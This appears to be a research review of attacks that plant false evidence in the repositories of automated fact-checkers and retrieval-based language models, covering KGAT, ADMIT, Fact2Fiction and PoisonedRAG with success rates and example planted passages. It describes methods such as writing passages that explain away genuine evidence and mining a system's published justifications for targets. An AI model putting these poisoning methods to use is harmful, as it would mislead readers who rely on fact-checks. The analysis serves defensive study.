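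Germain planted one document on a site with little traffic, and no genuine coverage competed with it. This is closer to a complete data void than anything in FEVER. He also published an article about invented traffic police officers who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described two of them as real.

The test concerns general question answering, not fact-checking. A question about who is best at something presupposes that someone is, which encourages the system to supply a name. A fact-checker would receive the claim that Germain had won a contest and could answer NEI, or at least detect that the only source was Germain's own website. Germain also ran a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, so his result doesn't give a success rate.

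Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about a later invented contest, in Paris, in which she came first. At least one of the systems still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because more pages now mentioned his contest, including his own BBC article, in which he said it was fictitious. If he is right, the first false story had partly filled the void, and the article exposing it had made it harder to displace.

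Golebiewski and boyd saw a similar risk after Sutherland Springs, where even headlines that denied the Antifa rumour could help spread it. They still recommend publishing good material, because if a search engine only removes bad pages, new ones can easily replace them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill voids in advance and pass warnings to chatbots about poorly covered subjects. Such counter-evidence would help but not solve the problem, since planted articles also changed many verdicts on Refuted claims in Du and colleagues' experiments.

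## Turning a supported claim into a refuted one

The attacks described so far were mostly meant to get a false or unsettled claim accepted. An attacker may also want a fact-checker to reject a true claim, perhaps to discredit an accurate news report. In the early experiments, attackers could easily stop KGAT from labelling a true claim Supported, but found it hard to make KGAT label it Refuted.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflaging attack overwrote genuine evidence with generated sentences that left out the crucial fact. KGAT's accuracy on Supported claims fell from 89.0% to 29.9%, and about 88% of the changed verdicts, counting Supported and Refuted claims together, became Not Enough Info (NEI). Another of their attacks aimed for the opposite verdict by swapping words in the evidence for similar ones and keeping the swaps that pushed the attacker's own verifier in that direction. The altered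 sentences were often garbled (the politician Ann Richards became one of the "daughters governors du Texas"), and KGAT's retriever selected only 42% of them. Accuracy on Supported claims fell to 68.9%, but 74% of the changed verdicts were again NEI.

### Why the attacker needs a counterclaim

To get a false claim accepted, an attacker can simply use a text generator to generate text that supports it. The retriever later searches with the same claim that was given to the generator, and the verifier judges that claim too.

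For a true claim, the generator needs a counterclaim, a statement that can't be true if the original claim is. The generator then has to write text that supports the counterclaim. The retriever also has to rank that text highly when it searches with the original claim, so the counterclaim must stay close to the subject.

The attack can fail before the generator writes anything, because some true claims are hard to falsify. Du and colleagues list "Girl is an album", a claim from FEVER, as one example. Changing "album" to "song" doesn't contradict the claim, because a song can have the same title as an album. "Girl is not an album" does contradict it, but gives the generator little to write about. For other claims, such as one that a person appears in the film *Stripes*, explicit negation is the only option, and language models of the time handled it poorly.

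Both steps failed for the claim "Bessie Smith was a singer". An automatic method produced the counterclaim that she was a vegetarian, which is compatible with being a singer. Du and colleagues then wrote a better counterclaim by hand: "Bessie Smith cannot sing." From this, Grover generated text about a kindergarten teacher of that name who was due to perform at an American football game. The excerpt doesn't include the claim that she can't sing, and her planned performance suggests that she can. The text generated from the vegetarian counterclaim also put her in a choir. Du and colleagues suspect that Grover kept drawing on what it had learned about the real singer in training.

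### Planted evidence that raised accuracy

The automatic method came from COVIDFact, which used it to turn true claims into false ones. It finds the most important word in a claim, measured by how much the other words attend to it in a language model, and replaces it with another word that the model suggests. Du and colleagues generated several versions of each claim and kept the one that a separate model scored as most contradictory. Some of the resulting sentences were strange, such as a claim about Ron Weasley in which the method changed "Harry Potter" to "Harry bee" but still described Ron as the wizard's best friend.

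The researchers gave the counterclaims to Grover and added the articles it generated to the repository. KGAT's accuracy on Supported claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%, so the attack slightly helped the fact-checker.

Du and colleagues then wrote counterclaims for 100 Supported claims themselves, so each one was certain to contradict the original. Accuracy went from 92% to 93%, a difference of one claim, so it is safer to say that the attack had no effect than that it backfired. They attribute this to the generator, Grover, which may fail to argue for the counterclaim or may even affirm the original. But they didn't count how many articles did so, and Grover sometimes did use the counterclaim. When given the counterclaim that Ron was the wizard's worst enemy, it repeated the phrase in its article. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from KGAT.

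### Handwritten counterclaims for 150 claims

Abdelnabi and Fritz tried again with 150 Supported claims. They also wrote the counterclaims by hand, but used the GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned for supporting generation. They wrote four kinds of counterclaim.

| Kind | True claim | Counterclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative that excludes the original | Shane Black was born in 1961 | Shane Black was born in 1950 |
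| Alternative that could also be true | Jack Falahee is a person who acts | Jack Falahee is a singer |
| Opposite | The Cretaceous ended | The Cretaceous still exists |
| Negation | The human brain contains a hypothalamus | It does not contain one |

This time, adding planted sentences beside the original evidence lowered accuracy, though Abdelnabi and Fritz describe the attack's success as limited. They also tested the planted sentences after removing the ones that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence. The table gives KGAT's results in per cent.

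| Evidence in the repository | Accuracy | Changed verdicts that became NEI |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 91.3 | – |
| Marked evidence removed | 42.0 | 86.4 |
| Marked evidence removed, planted evidence added | 52.6 | 38.4 |

Oddly, KGAT did better with misleading evidence than with missing evidence. It labelled 63 of the 150 claims correctly after the removal and 79 after the planting, so the planted text must have changed at least 16 verdicts back to Supported.

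Some of the planted sentences actually supported the original claim. For the claim that a work called *In the End* was positively reviewed, the counterclaim was that it was negatively reviewed, but GPT-2 wrote that the film "received generally positive reviews". Other sentences may have contradicted the claim on one point while repeating so much of the rest that KGAT classified them as support. Without the marked evidence, the verifier often had no relevant text and returned NEI. Adding a sentence on the right subject could lead it to return one of the other verdicts, sometimes the correct one.

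The falling share of NEI verdicts shows that the planted text also worked as intended on some claims. KGAT lost 74 correct verdicts when the evidence was removed. If 86.4% of those became NEI, about 10 became Refuted. With planted evidence it lost 58, but if 38.4% of those became NEI, about 36 became Refuted, or 24% of all the claims. These are estimates, because the percentages cover every changed verdict, including changes to claims that KGAT had originally got wrong. Deleting the evidence reduced accuracy more, but planting evidence was more than three times as effective at changing correct verdicts to Refuted.

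But that attacker would also have to remove the original evidence, which requires replace access. Neither team tried claim-aligned rewriting on true claims, although a handwritten counterclaim would make it possible. A sentence that supports the claim refutes the counterclaim, so the method would have words to change. The annotators of VitaminC made such edits by hand.

### Three contradictions against one sentence

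One of the 150 claims is that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. The genuine evidence supports this and dates the film to 1997. The counterclaim names Columbia Pictures instead, and GPT-2 wrote three sentences in which Columbia released the film in 2004, 2009 and 2012. KGAT's retriever selected all three along with the original. The verifier's verdict was still Supported, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

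Abdelnabi and Fritz give three more examples in which the verdict survived.

| Claim | Planted alternative | Planted sentences | Confidence in Supported, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *House* is an American medical drama | Sitcom | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food* | Columbia Pictures | 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Black Canary is a DC Comics character | Marvel | 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
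| Tim Roth is an English actor | American actor | 4 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

The verifier reached the right answer even though most of the evidence sentences were false, but Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that this reflects a weakness rather than robustness. They call the behaviour "only finding Waldo", after the picture books in which the reader searches a crowd for one figure. On their account, the verifier looks for any evidence that agrees with the claim and ignores the rest. One genuine supporting sentence would then be enough to keep a true claim Supported, and one planted sentence could get a false claim marked Supported, however much genuine evidence contradicts it. This would explain why it is so hard to turn Supported into Refuted and so easy to do the opposite.

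KGAT's weighted average could explain this, because it favours sentences whose words closely match the claim. A sentence that agrees with a claim can repeat all of its words, while one that contradicts it usually has to differ in a key word. The weighting would favour the agreeing sentence in both examples, since only the original sentence in the *Soul Food* example contains "Fox 2000 Pictures" and only the planted sentence in the Telemundo example contains "English".

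A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the weights might be. Suppose the original *Soul Food* sentence gives Supported a probability of 0.98 and the other four sentences each give it 0.20. For a final confidence of 0.86, the original's weight *w* has to satisfy

0.98*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) = 0.86,

so *w* is about 0.85. One sentence would have more than five times the weight of the other four together. Abdelnabi and Fritz didn't publish the actual weights, which would be a direct way to test the explanation.

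The last two rows of the table are evidence against the strong version of the theory. KGAT's confidence fell by 0.39 in both, so the contradictions clearly affected it. It also labels 71% of Refuted claims correctly on clean evidence, which would be hard to do without detecting contradiction. The examples better fit a weaker version, in which KGAT gives agreement more weight than contradiction when the evidence conflicts.

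### Other explanations for the resistance

Some of the planted sentences may not contradict the claims. An actor can be both English and American, just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian under FEVER's guidelines. By that standard, the four sentences about Tim Roth do not refute the claim, and Supported is the right verdict. One of the *Soul Food* sentences describes a later release on VHS, so Fox could still have released the film first. The planted dates also disagree with one another, so a careful human reader might also have trusted the original sentence.

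This surely explains part of the result, but it fits the Black Canary example less well, since the planted sentences attribute the character to a rival publisher. Abdelnabi and Fritz say that KGAT kept its verdict in many cases where the planted text logically refuted the claim. They don't say how many or break the results down by kind of counterclaim. If counterclaims about birth years failed to change the verdict as often as those about second careers, the weakness of the counterclaims would not be the main reason for the result.

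A simpler test would leave out the generator. Du and colleagues did this when they appended false claims word for word, which cut KGAT's accuracy on those claims to 23.8%. The equivalent here is to append a handwritten counterclaim to the article that supports the true claim. Neither paper reports this test, so the comparison between the two directions does not separate differences in the verifier from differences in the quality of the planted text.

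The verifier's language model may have learned that Fox 2000 released *Soul Food*, which would have led it to discount text that gave a different answer. Du and colleagues think such knowledge helps protect Refuted claims from planted evidence.

But prior knowledge should protect verdicts on both true and false claims. A model that has learned who released *Soul Food* should be no more likely to accept a false claim about the release than to reject the true one. Yet KGAT accepted many false claims once a rewritten sentence supported them. Prior knowledge could make both attacks harder without explaining why one is so much harder than the other.

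The removal test also counts against the model's prior knowledge as the main explanation. Without the marked evidence, KGAT kept the verdict Supported for only 42% of claims, and some of those may have had further support in sentences that the annotators hadn't marked. KGAT's own knowledge was evidently too weak to sustain most of its verdicts. The generator's prior knowledge may have interfered more with the attack, as in the Bessie Smith example.

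**Training without conflicting evidence.** KGAT was not trained on claims with conflicting evidence. In its training data, a supporting sentence among irrelevant ones meant Supported, and a refuting sentence among irrelevant ones meant Refuted. When both kinds of sentence are present, these patterns lead to opposite verdicts. Abdelnabi and Fritz offer this gap in training as the likely origin of the preference for evidence that agrees with the claim, so it is more a complement to their theory than an alternative. By itself, though, it doesn't explain why a verifier would favor one verdict over the other.

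The label imbalance in FEVER's training data may contribute to this pattern. The data has about 80,000 Supported claims but only 29,000 Refuted ones and 35,000 NEI. Unless the training corrects for this, a verifier may default to Supported when it is uncertain, because that label was correct most often. This would produce the same pattern as a preference for agreement, but neither paper considers it. Retraining KGAT on equal numbers of each label would show how much of the pattern the imbalance explains.

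Weak counterclaims and a preference for agreement are the best supported of these explanations, and both probably contributed. The evidence for the preference comes from one family of verifiers and a handful of printed examples, so the preference is a reasonable hypothesis about KGAT but much less certain for fact-checkers in general.

### Newer fact-checkers and the direction of the change

Two later studies attacked fact-checkers built on large language models, trying to make them refute true claims and support false ones. The attacks in both studies often succeeded, but neither study reports separate results for true and false claims in its main text or appendices.

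In ADMIT, Wu and colleagues used 50 Supported and 50 Refuted claims from each dataset, and counted an attack as successful only if the verdict changed to the opposite one. The even split makes it possible to work out a minimum. Even if the attack succeeded on all 50 Refuted claims, any further successes must have been on Supported claims:

Supported claims turned to Refuted ≥ total successes − 50

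The table applies this to GPT-4o when it read ten passages and the attacker had planted five.

| Dataset | Successes out of 100 | Minimum number of Supported claims turned to Refuted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 82 | 32 |
| Climate-FEVER | 67 | 17 |
| FEVER | 63 | 13 |
| HealthVer | 59 | 9 |

On SciFact, the attack reversed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 64% of the true claims, even though at least half of the evidence the model read was clean. The rate for KGAT was roughly 24%, even after the marked evidence was removed. True claims were therefore much more vulnerable with GPT-4o than in the 2022 experiments, where they were nearly immune.

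A smaller asymmetry could still exist. The 63 successes on FEVER might be 32 false claims and 31 true ones, or 50 false claims and 13 true ones. With a single planted passage, there were 44 successes on FEVER, and all of them could have been false claims.

Better generators probably account for much of the change. ADMIT doesn't need a separate counterclaim, because the attacker asks a language model to argue against the claim directly. The model also reads evidence for the claim before it writes, so it can try to explain that evidence away. For the true claim that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, the model invented a news report in which another man had performed the scenes and the studio had added DiCaprio's likeness digitally. GPT-2's sentences about *Soul Food* named a different studio but didn't explain the evidence that Fox had released the film.

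The verifier may also respond to contradiction more readily than KGAT did. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o1-mini gave the label Refuted to the claim that the rapper Jay-Z approved of *The Grey Album*, with the explanation that his team had sent a cease-and-desist letter. The generator and the verifier both changed between the studies, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

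*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that break a claim into smaller questions and check each one. The attack coordinates its false answers so that they don't contradict one another, which avoids one weakness of the *Soul Food* sentences. The paper uses only claims that the system had correctly labelled Supported or Refuted before the attack, but doesn't report how many there were of each, so readers can't calculate even a minimum for how often supported claims became refuted.

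The simplest comparison attack that He and colleagues ran comes close to the missing test with handwritten counterclaims. For a false claim, they planted the claim itself, and for a true one, a statement that the claim was false. On DEFAME, one of the systems tested, this reversed between 18% and 20% of the verdicts on 269 claims, depending on how much text they planted. The old asymmetry persists in a modern fact-checker if nearly all of those were false claims that became Supported, but not if the two kinds of claim changed equally often. Both teams had to set a target verdict for every claim before they could score an attack, so they could check this with the results they already have.

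## Planted passages against fact-checkers built on large language models

ADMIT and Fact2Fiction attack fact-checkers built on general-purpose language models. Unlike KGAT, which was trained on FEVER's labels and reads only five sentences, these newer systems prompt a model to check a claim against whole passages. The model writes a justification along with its verdict, and some systems let it search again if the first results don't settle the claim.

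*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives one reason to think these changes would make planting harder and one reason to doubt it, though its own experiments used a classifier. A language model can compare passages, which might expose a false one. But it also follows instructions, so an attacker could hide a command in a passage. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that the attacker doesn't need hidden commands, because false information in ordinary prose can also mislead a model, and filters that look for commands will miss it.

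The ADMIT experiments support Schlichtkrull's argument. GPT-4o returned the attacker's verdict on only 5% to 11% of claims, depending on the benchmark, when given five passages containing a command, and on 59% to 82% when given five passages of plain false information.

### Passages prepared against the counter-evidence

Wu and colleagues published ADMIT in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. In ADMIT, the attacker knows the claim and can search the web, but has no information about the fact-checker's repository, retriever or model. The attacker can add passages to the repository but can't change or delete existing ones.

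The attacker first gathers web text that contradicts the desired verdict, since the fact-checker will probably find it too. A language model then writes a short passage supporting that verdict, taking the opposing text into account, and revises it if a stand-in verifier still returns a different answer. One false claim was that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. Passages that flatly denied Amsterdam's status failed. The passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but The Hague as the capital in practice, so the verifier could return Supported without discounting the genuine evidence. Generating five passages for one claim cost between 40 and 70 US cents.

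Wu and colleagues tested the attack on four benchmarks: FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change) and HealthVer (claims about health). From each, they took 50 Supported and 50 Refuted claims that GPT-4o labelled correctly with clean evidence, and planted one to five passages per claim. They always used GPT-4o as the stand-in verifier, but tried the same passages on ten other models. The eleven models, all from before 2026, include four closed models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) and seven open models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

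With five planted passages, the average attack success rate was 86% when the verifier read five retrieved passages and 75% when it read ten. The first setting is close to replace access, because the planted passages can fill all five places and leave the verifier with no clean evidence, even though the attacker has deleted nothing. The second planted passage raised average success by 16.8 points, the third and fourth added only 5.0 and 3.1, and the fifth, which can push out the last clean passage, added 15.5. When the verifier reads ten passages, at least half of the retrieved text is clean, so 75% is the better measure of how these models deal with conflicting evidence.

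### Persuasion and retrieval

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues built for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, was the strongest of the older attacks in the comparison. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), each planted passage states the attacker's answer as fact and includes extra text that helps the retriever find it. The passages don't address opposing evidence.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent from Wu and colleagues' results, averaged over the four benchmarks. The attacker planted five passages and the verifier read ten.

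| Verifier | Hidden command | PoisonedRAG | ADMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 25.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 57.3 | 67.8 |
| o1-mini | 13.5 | 49.8 | 62.5 |

Retrieval can't explain ADMIT's lead over PoisonedRAG, because the retriever found at least 99% of the passages from both. When Wu and colleagues removed the opposing evidence and the stand-in verifier from their method, the retriever still found nearly all the passages, but the attack's success rate against o1-mini on FEVER fell by about 32 points. For most of the claims on which the attack now failed, o1-mini's verdict was NEI (not enough information), possibly because passages written independently contradicted one another.

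In the 2022 experiments, a planted sentence usually succeeded if it reached the verifier and clearly agreed with the claim. A passage that only asserts the claim still works on a language model about half the time, but a passage that also accounts for the evidence against the claim works considerably better.

Models trained to reason at length before answering were not clearly safer. Under the same conditions, the attacks' average success rate was about 71% against DeepSeek-R1 and 78% against QwQ, compared with an overall average of 75%. o1-mini did better than both.

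### One passage among 5.4 million

A single planted passage led LLaMA3.3-70B to the attacker's verdict on 58% of FEVER claims. The repository's size, 5.4 million passages, offers little protection because the retriever nearly always includes the planted one among the ten it gives the verifier. When the verifier received only five passages, the success rate was lower, at 48%, perhaps because the lower-ranked clean passages in a set of ten are less relevant to the claim.

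The 58% success rate against LLaMA3.3-70B may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues tested every model on claims that GPT-4o had labelled correctly, without first checking how the other models labelled them. If LLaMA3.3-70B already got some of these claims wrong in the attacker's favour, they count as successes. The paper reports no results for LLaMA3.3-70B without a planted passage, so these errors can't be subtracted. GPT-4o's results mostly avoid this problem, and one planted passage still changed its verdict to the attacker's on 44% of FEVER claims.

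The same planted passage can also affect models differently. In one test, three models checked the claim that the sea level at Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, isn't rising. The planted passage, which the retriever ranked third out of ten, cited a supposed leaked ministry report that sea levels were stable. LLaMA3.3-70B relied on the report and labelled the false claim Supported. GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report in their justifications but based their verdicts on the clean evidence that the sea is rising.

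Some justifications don't fit their verdicts. In every successful attack, the justification stated the attacker's verdict, but Wu and colleagues found that some hedged it. In one case, o1-mini returned Refuted even though its justification rejected the planted passage and agreed with the genuine evidence. A website that displayed only that label would publish a false verdict, although anyone who read the justification would learn the truth.

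### A fact-checker that searches again

Wu and colleagues found that, on three of four benchmarks, planted passages misled a fact-checker that could search repeatedly more often than one that searched once. The first was an agent built on GPT-4o, which writes its own search queries, reads five passages per search and decides whether to continue. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims, depending on the benchmark. Against GPT-4o with a single search of five passages, it succeeded on 78% to 81% of claims on three benchmarks and 95% on the fourth, SciFact.

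More searching didn't help because the agent kept searching for the same subject, and its searches returned at least 98% of the planted passages. It also tended to give a definite verdict when the evidence conflicted. But each search again returned only five passages, so planted text could fill a whole page of results. The agent might do better with ten, but this wasn't tested.

ADMIT's approach also worked on claims that combine several facts. In a small test on 50 such claims, one planted passage per claim, covering all its parts, misled GPT-4o on 42% of them, about the same rate as for simple FEVER claims under similar conditions. However, the verifier in this test judged each claim as a whole.

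### Splitting a claim into questions

In work published at the AI conference AAAI, He and colleagues attacked two systems, InFact and DEFAME, that check a claim in parts. InFact writes a list of questions about the claim, searches for an answer to each and combines the answers into a verdict. It won a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. DEFAME has no fixed list of questions. According to *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026), it plans which tools to use, collects and summarises the evidence, and judges the claim, and it can go through these steps up to three times.

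He and colleagues also used AVeriTeC. Each claim comes with its own collection of web documents, 823 on average, and can receive one of four verdicts: Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence (corresponding to NEI) or Conflicting Evidence. They ran both systems on GPT-4o mini.

One of their examples shows how splitting can protect a verdict. The false claim is that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. In PoisonedRAG's passage, close friends of Connery confirm that he wrote it. This supports the claim as a whole, but a system that splits the claim into questions may also check who first published the story. The planted passage doesn't answer that question, so the retriever is more likely to return genuine evidence, which traces the letter to Scoopertino, a satirical website. That one answer can be enough to refute the claim, even if planted text has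 corrupted some of the others.

The table shows PoisonedRAG's results, in per cent, when the attacker planted text equal to 8% of the clean documents, about 66 items per claim. "Simple" is a comparison system that searches once with the whole claim.

| System | Planted share of retrieved evidence | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88.1 | 57.4 |
| DEFAME | 83.9 | 42.4 |
| InFact | 63.2 | 45.3 |

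He and colleagues attribute the lower success against DEFAME and InFact to planted text being harder to retrieve and doing less damage when it is retrieved. The first reason fits InFact, where the planted share fell by 25 points. It hardly applies to DEFAME, which retrieved nearly as much planted text as the simple system but had a reversal rate 15 points lower, so its resistance must arise after retrieval. Splitting the claim may explain that resistance, but the three systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting.

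Fact2Fiction removes much of this protection by splitting the claim as well. A language model lists the questions that a fact-checker would probably ask, chooses false answers that agree with one another, and writes evidence for each answer. With planted text equal to 1% of the clean documents, about eight items per claim, Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's, compared with 33.5% and 35.8% for PoisonedRAG. Against the simple system, the two attacks were one point apart, at 43.4% and 42.4%, so at this rate the extra planning made little difference unless the target also split the claim.

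InFact's result is striking because planted text made up only a quarter of what the system retrieved at the 1% rate, compared with almost two-thirds for DEFAME. A system that combines several answers can apparently give a wrong verdict when only a few of those answers are false, if the verdict depends on them.

### Published justifications

An attacker can identify those answers by reading the system's justification. In He and colleagues' study, the attacker submits the claim before planting anything and receives the verdict and the reasons for it. Public services work in a similar way, including social media chatbots that check posts on request.

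An attacker can use a fact-checker's justification to work out what a planted passage has to contradict. For example, the system refuted the claim that a new law in New Zealand bans gardening. Its justification was that the law places minor limits on community gardening but leaves people free to grow food for themselves and trade it. An attacker can learn from this that the verdict depends on what the law allows, not on how the public reacted to it, and that the passage has to deny that people are still free to grow and trade their own food. Merely saying that the law restricts gardening would not contradict the system's reason.

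He and colleagues measured both benefits by removing them one at a time. The table gives the share of verdicts reversed, in per cent.

| Use of the justification | DEFAME, 1% | InFact, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 42.4 | 46.0 | 63.6 | 59.9 |
| Not used to write the false answers | 40.9 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 53.3 |
| Not used to divide the text among questions | 34.6 | 33.6 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

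When the attacker could plant only about eight items, knowing which questions mattered helped much more than knowing what to contradict. That makes sense, because the attack can list up to ten questions, and eight items spread evenly over ten leave some with nothing. Without information about which questions mattered, Fact2Fiction did no better than PoisonedRAG against InFact. At the 8% rate, there was enough planted text for every question, and knowing which ones mattered helped less.

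The 12-point loss for InFact probably overstates how much the justification helps an attacker. The comparison was with an attacker who divides the text evenly among the questions, but few real attackers would treat every question as equally important. Most people could guess from the claim alone that the wording of the New Zealand law matters more than the public reaction. A fairer test would let a language model rank the questions without seeing the justification.

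He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Hiding a fact-checker's justification would leave readers no way to catch its mistakes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, cite research in which professional fact-checkers asked for explanations that include the evidence behind a verdict and what remains uncertain. Hiding it would also do little against ADMIT, which never consults the target system.

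### Reversed and undecided verdicts

He and colleagues report that on DEFAME at the 1% rate, the attack reversed 42.4% of verdicts and made 55.8% wrong in some way, including those reversals. All the claims had been correctly labelled Supported or Refuted before the attack, so the 13.4% that were wrong but not reversed must have ended as "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The table gives the same calculation for other conditions, in per cent.

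| System and model | Planting rate | Reversed | Undecided | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42.4 | 13.4 | 44.2 |
| InFact, GPT-4o mini | 1% | 46.0 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| DEFAME, Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1% | 24.4 | 16.8 | 58.8 |
| DEFAME, DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 25.5 | 5.1 | 69.4 |
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 8% | 63.6 | 11.1 | 25.3 |
| InFact, GPT-4o mini | 8% | 59.9 | 17.1 | 23.0 |

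With GPT-4o mini at the 1% rate, about a quarter of DEFAME's wrong verdicts and 30% of InFact's were undecided. For KGAT, fewer than 5% of the verdicts that claim-aligned rewriting changed became NEI. AVeriTeC's extra verdict for conflicting evidence may explain part of the difference.

Better planted text seems to produce fewer undecided verdicts. The crudest attack, which just plants the claim itself when the claim is false, left DEFAME undecided on 17.1% of claims and reversed its verdict on 17.8%. Fact2Fiction produced about three reversals for each undecided verdict at the 1% rate and nearly six at 8%.

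The underlying model mattered at least as much as the attack. Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reversed nearly the same share of verdicts, but Gemini was undecided more than three times as often. The two would look equally robust by attack success rate alone, even though DeepSeek-V3 kept 69% of its correct verdicts and Gemini only 59%.

Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack. He and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary between runs, and they selected claims that each system had labelled correctly once. A second run on clean evidence would presumably have produced a few wrong verdicts too, many of which might have been undecided. They report no such run, so it is unclear how much of the 13.4% on DEFAME is ordinary variation.

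GPT-4o answered NEI much less often in the ADMIT experiments. On FEVER, with five planted passages and five retrieved, it gave the attacker's verdict on 81 claims, NEI on 10 and the correct verdict on 9. With one planted passage, the figures were 43, 4 and 53. Counting NEI as a success for the attacker would raise the success rate with five planted passages from 81% to 91%.

### Whether NEI is a failure

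Abdelnabi and Fritz treat "not enough information" (NEI) as a verdict an attacker may want. Wu and colleagues count it as a failed attack but say it may be a reasonable answer when the evidence conflicts. Both positions are defensible because they judge the verdict by different standards.

"Not enough information" (NEI) can be the best verdict given the retrieved evidence. If five passages say that a drug works, five say that it doesn't, and nothing in the text shows which to trust, a careful person with only those ten passages would decline to decide. The passages in the ADMIT experiments had no publisher or date, although Wu and colleagues point out that real fact-checkers use such details to judge credibility. Without them, a verifier has less reason to prefer the genuine passages over the planted ones.

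An NEI verdict is worse than the system's verdict before the attack, since the system had judged every claim in Fact2Fiction's test correctly on clean evidence. An attacker who gets NEI has used a handful of documents to make a settled question look open. That would be enough for someone who wants to keep a debunked rumour alive or cast doubt on an accurate report. It is still less harmful than a reversal, because the fact-checker doesn't endorse a falsehood.

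How much harm an NEI verdict does also depends on what the system displays with it. If the system reports "conflicting evidence" and lists the sources on each side, readers can check them and may recognise that one side consists of unknown websites. An NEI verdict shown alone looks the same as the verdict on a claim that nobody has investigated. AVeriTeC has separate labels for the two situations, but He and colleagues combine them in their measure of wrong verdicts, so their results don't show how often DEFAME and InFact identified the conflict.

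Current systems may not reliably identify conflicts between passages. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the second shared competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on the "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" labels. In their own experiment, which involved no attack, they gave 300 claims with fixed evidence to models of different sizes. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while one with 27 billion from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model withheld a verdict much more often and was no more accurate when it gave one. The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, and the systems they tested still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. A model can therefore return "not enough evidence" because it is generally cautious, without having detected that two passages disagree.

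A system's design can also avoid undecided verdicts. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each piece of evidence for how directly it addresses the claim, how well its details match, how reliable its source seems and how much it adds. It sums the scores for each side, and the side with the higher total determines the verdict. The verdict is Refuted if the totals tie or the winning evidence turns out to be insufficient. CoVer was right 86.0% of the time on posts from the social network X about which users had written opposing notes.

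That figure looks less impressive given the mix of labels in the test. Of the 33,686 posts, 27,445 are labeled Refuted, so a system that always answered Refuted would be right 81.5% of the time. When both labels count equally, CoVer's accuracy is 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Defaulting to Refuted makes false claims harder to push through, but an attacker who wants a true claim rejected would only have to make the two sides equally strong. With NEI as the default, a tie would at least not have produced the Refuted verdict that attacker wants.

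Here too, a system can report a falsehood without endorsing it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the responses, but a language model used to assess them classified only 35 as clearly endorsing it and 9 more as unclear. Some responses mentioned the planted answer in order to question it. Fact-checkers that output a fixed label avoid most of this ambiguity. But when o1-mini labelled a claim Refuted while its justification rejected the planted evidence, the label alone overstated the attack's success.

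The simplest remedy is to publish how many verdicts the attack reversed, how many became NEI, how many became "conflicting evidence" and how many stayed correct, along with the same figures for a repeat run without the attack. Readers could then decide how to count NEI.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. The newer evidence here comes from question answering and research reports, where a system finds an answer instead of labelling a claim.

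Some newer models abstain far more often. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compared six models under five kinds of planting attack and found that gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer, so it rarely gave the attacker's answer. GPT-4o mini, which ran DEFAME and InFact in the main Fact2Fiction experiments, fell between gpt-5-mini and the more easily misled models. If this pattern carries over to fact-checking, attacks on newer models may end in NEI verdicts more often, and how a study counts those verdicts will largely determine how successful the attack appears.

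Models don't always abstain, though. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a false article placed first in the search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the model could run unlimited searches. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the truthful sources contained enough information to answer the questions.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search at length and then write a report. They built six agents by combining two open-source frameworks with three models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and counted a failure only when the report stated the false conclusion as its own. Without planted text, no report failed. With one misleading document, an average of 54.7% failed, and adding more documents made little difference. Timing mattered much more. The failure rate was 40.5% when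 the document arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. The agents' later research evidently corrected some of the early errors, which is more encouraging than the ADMIT study's result for its search agent.

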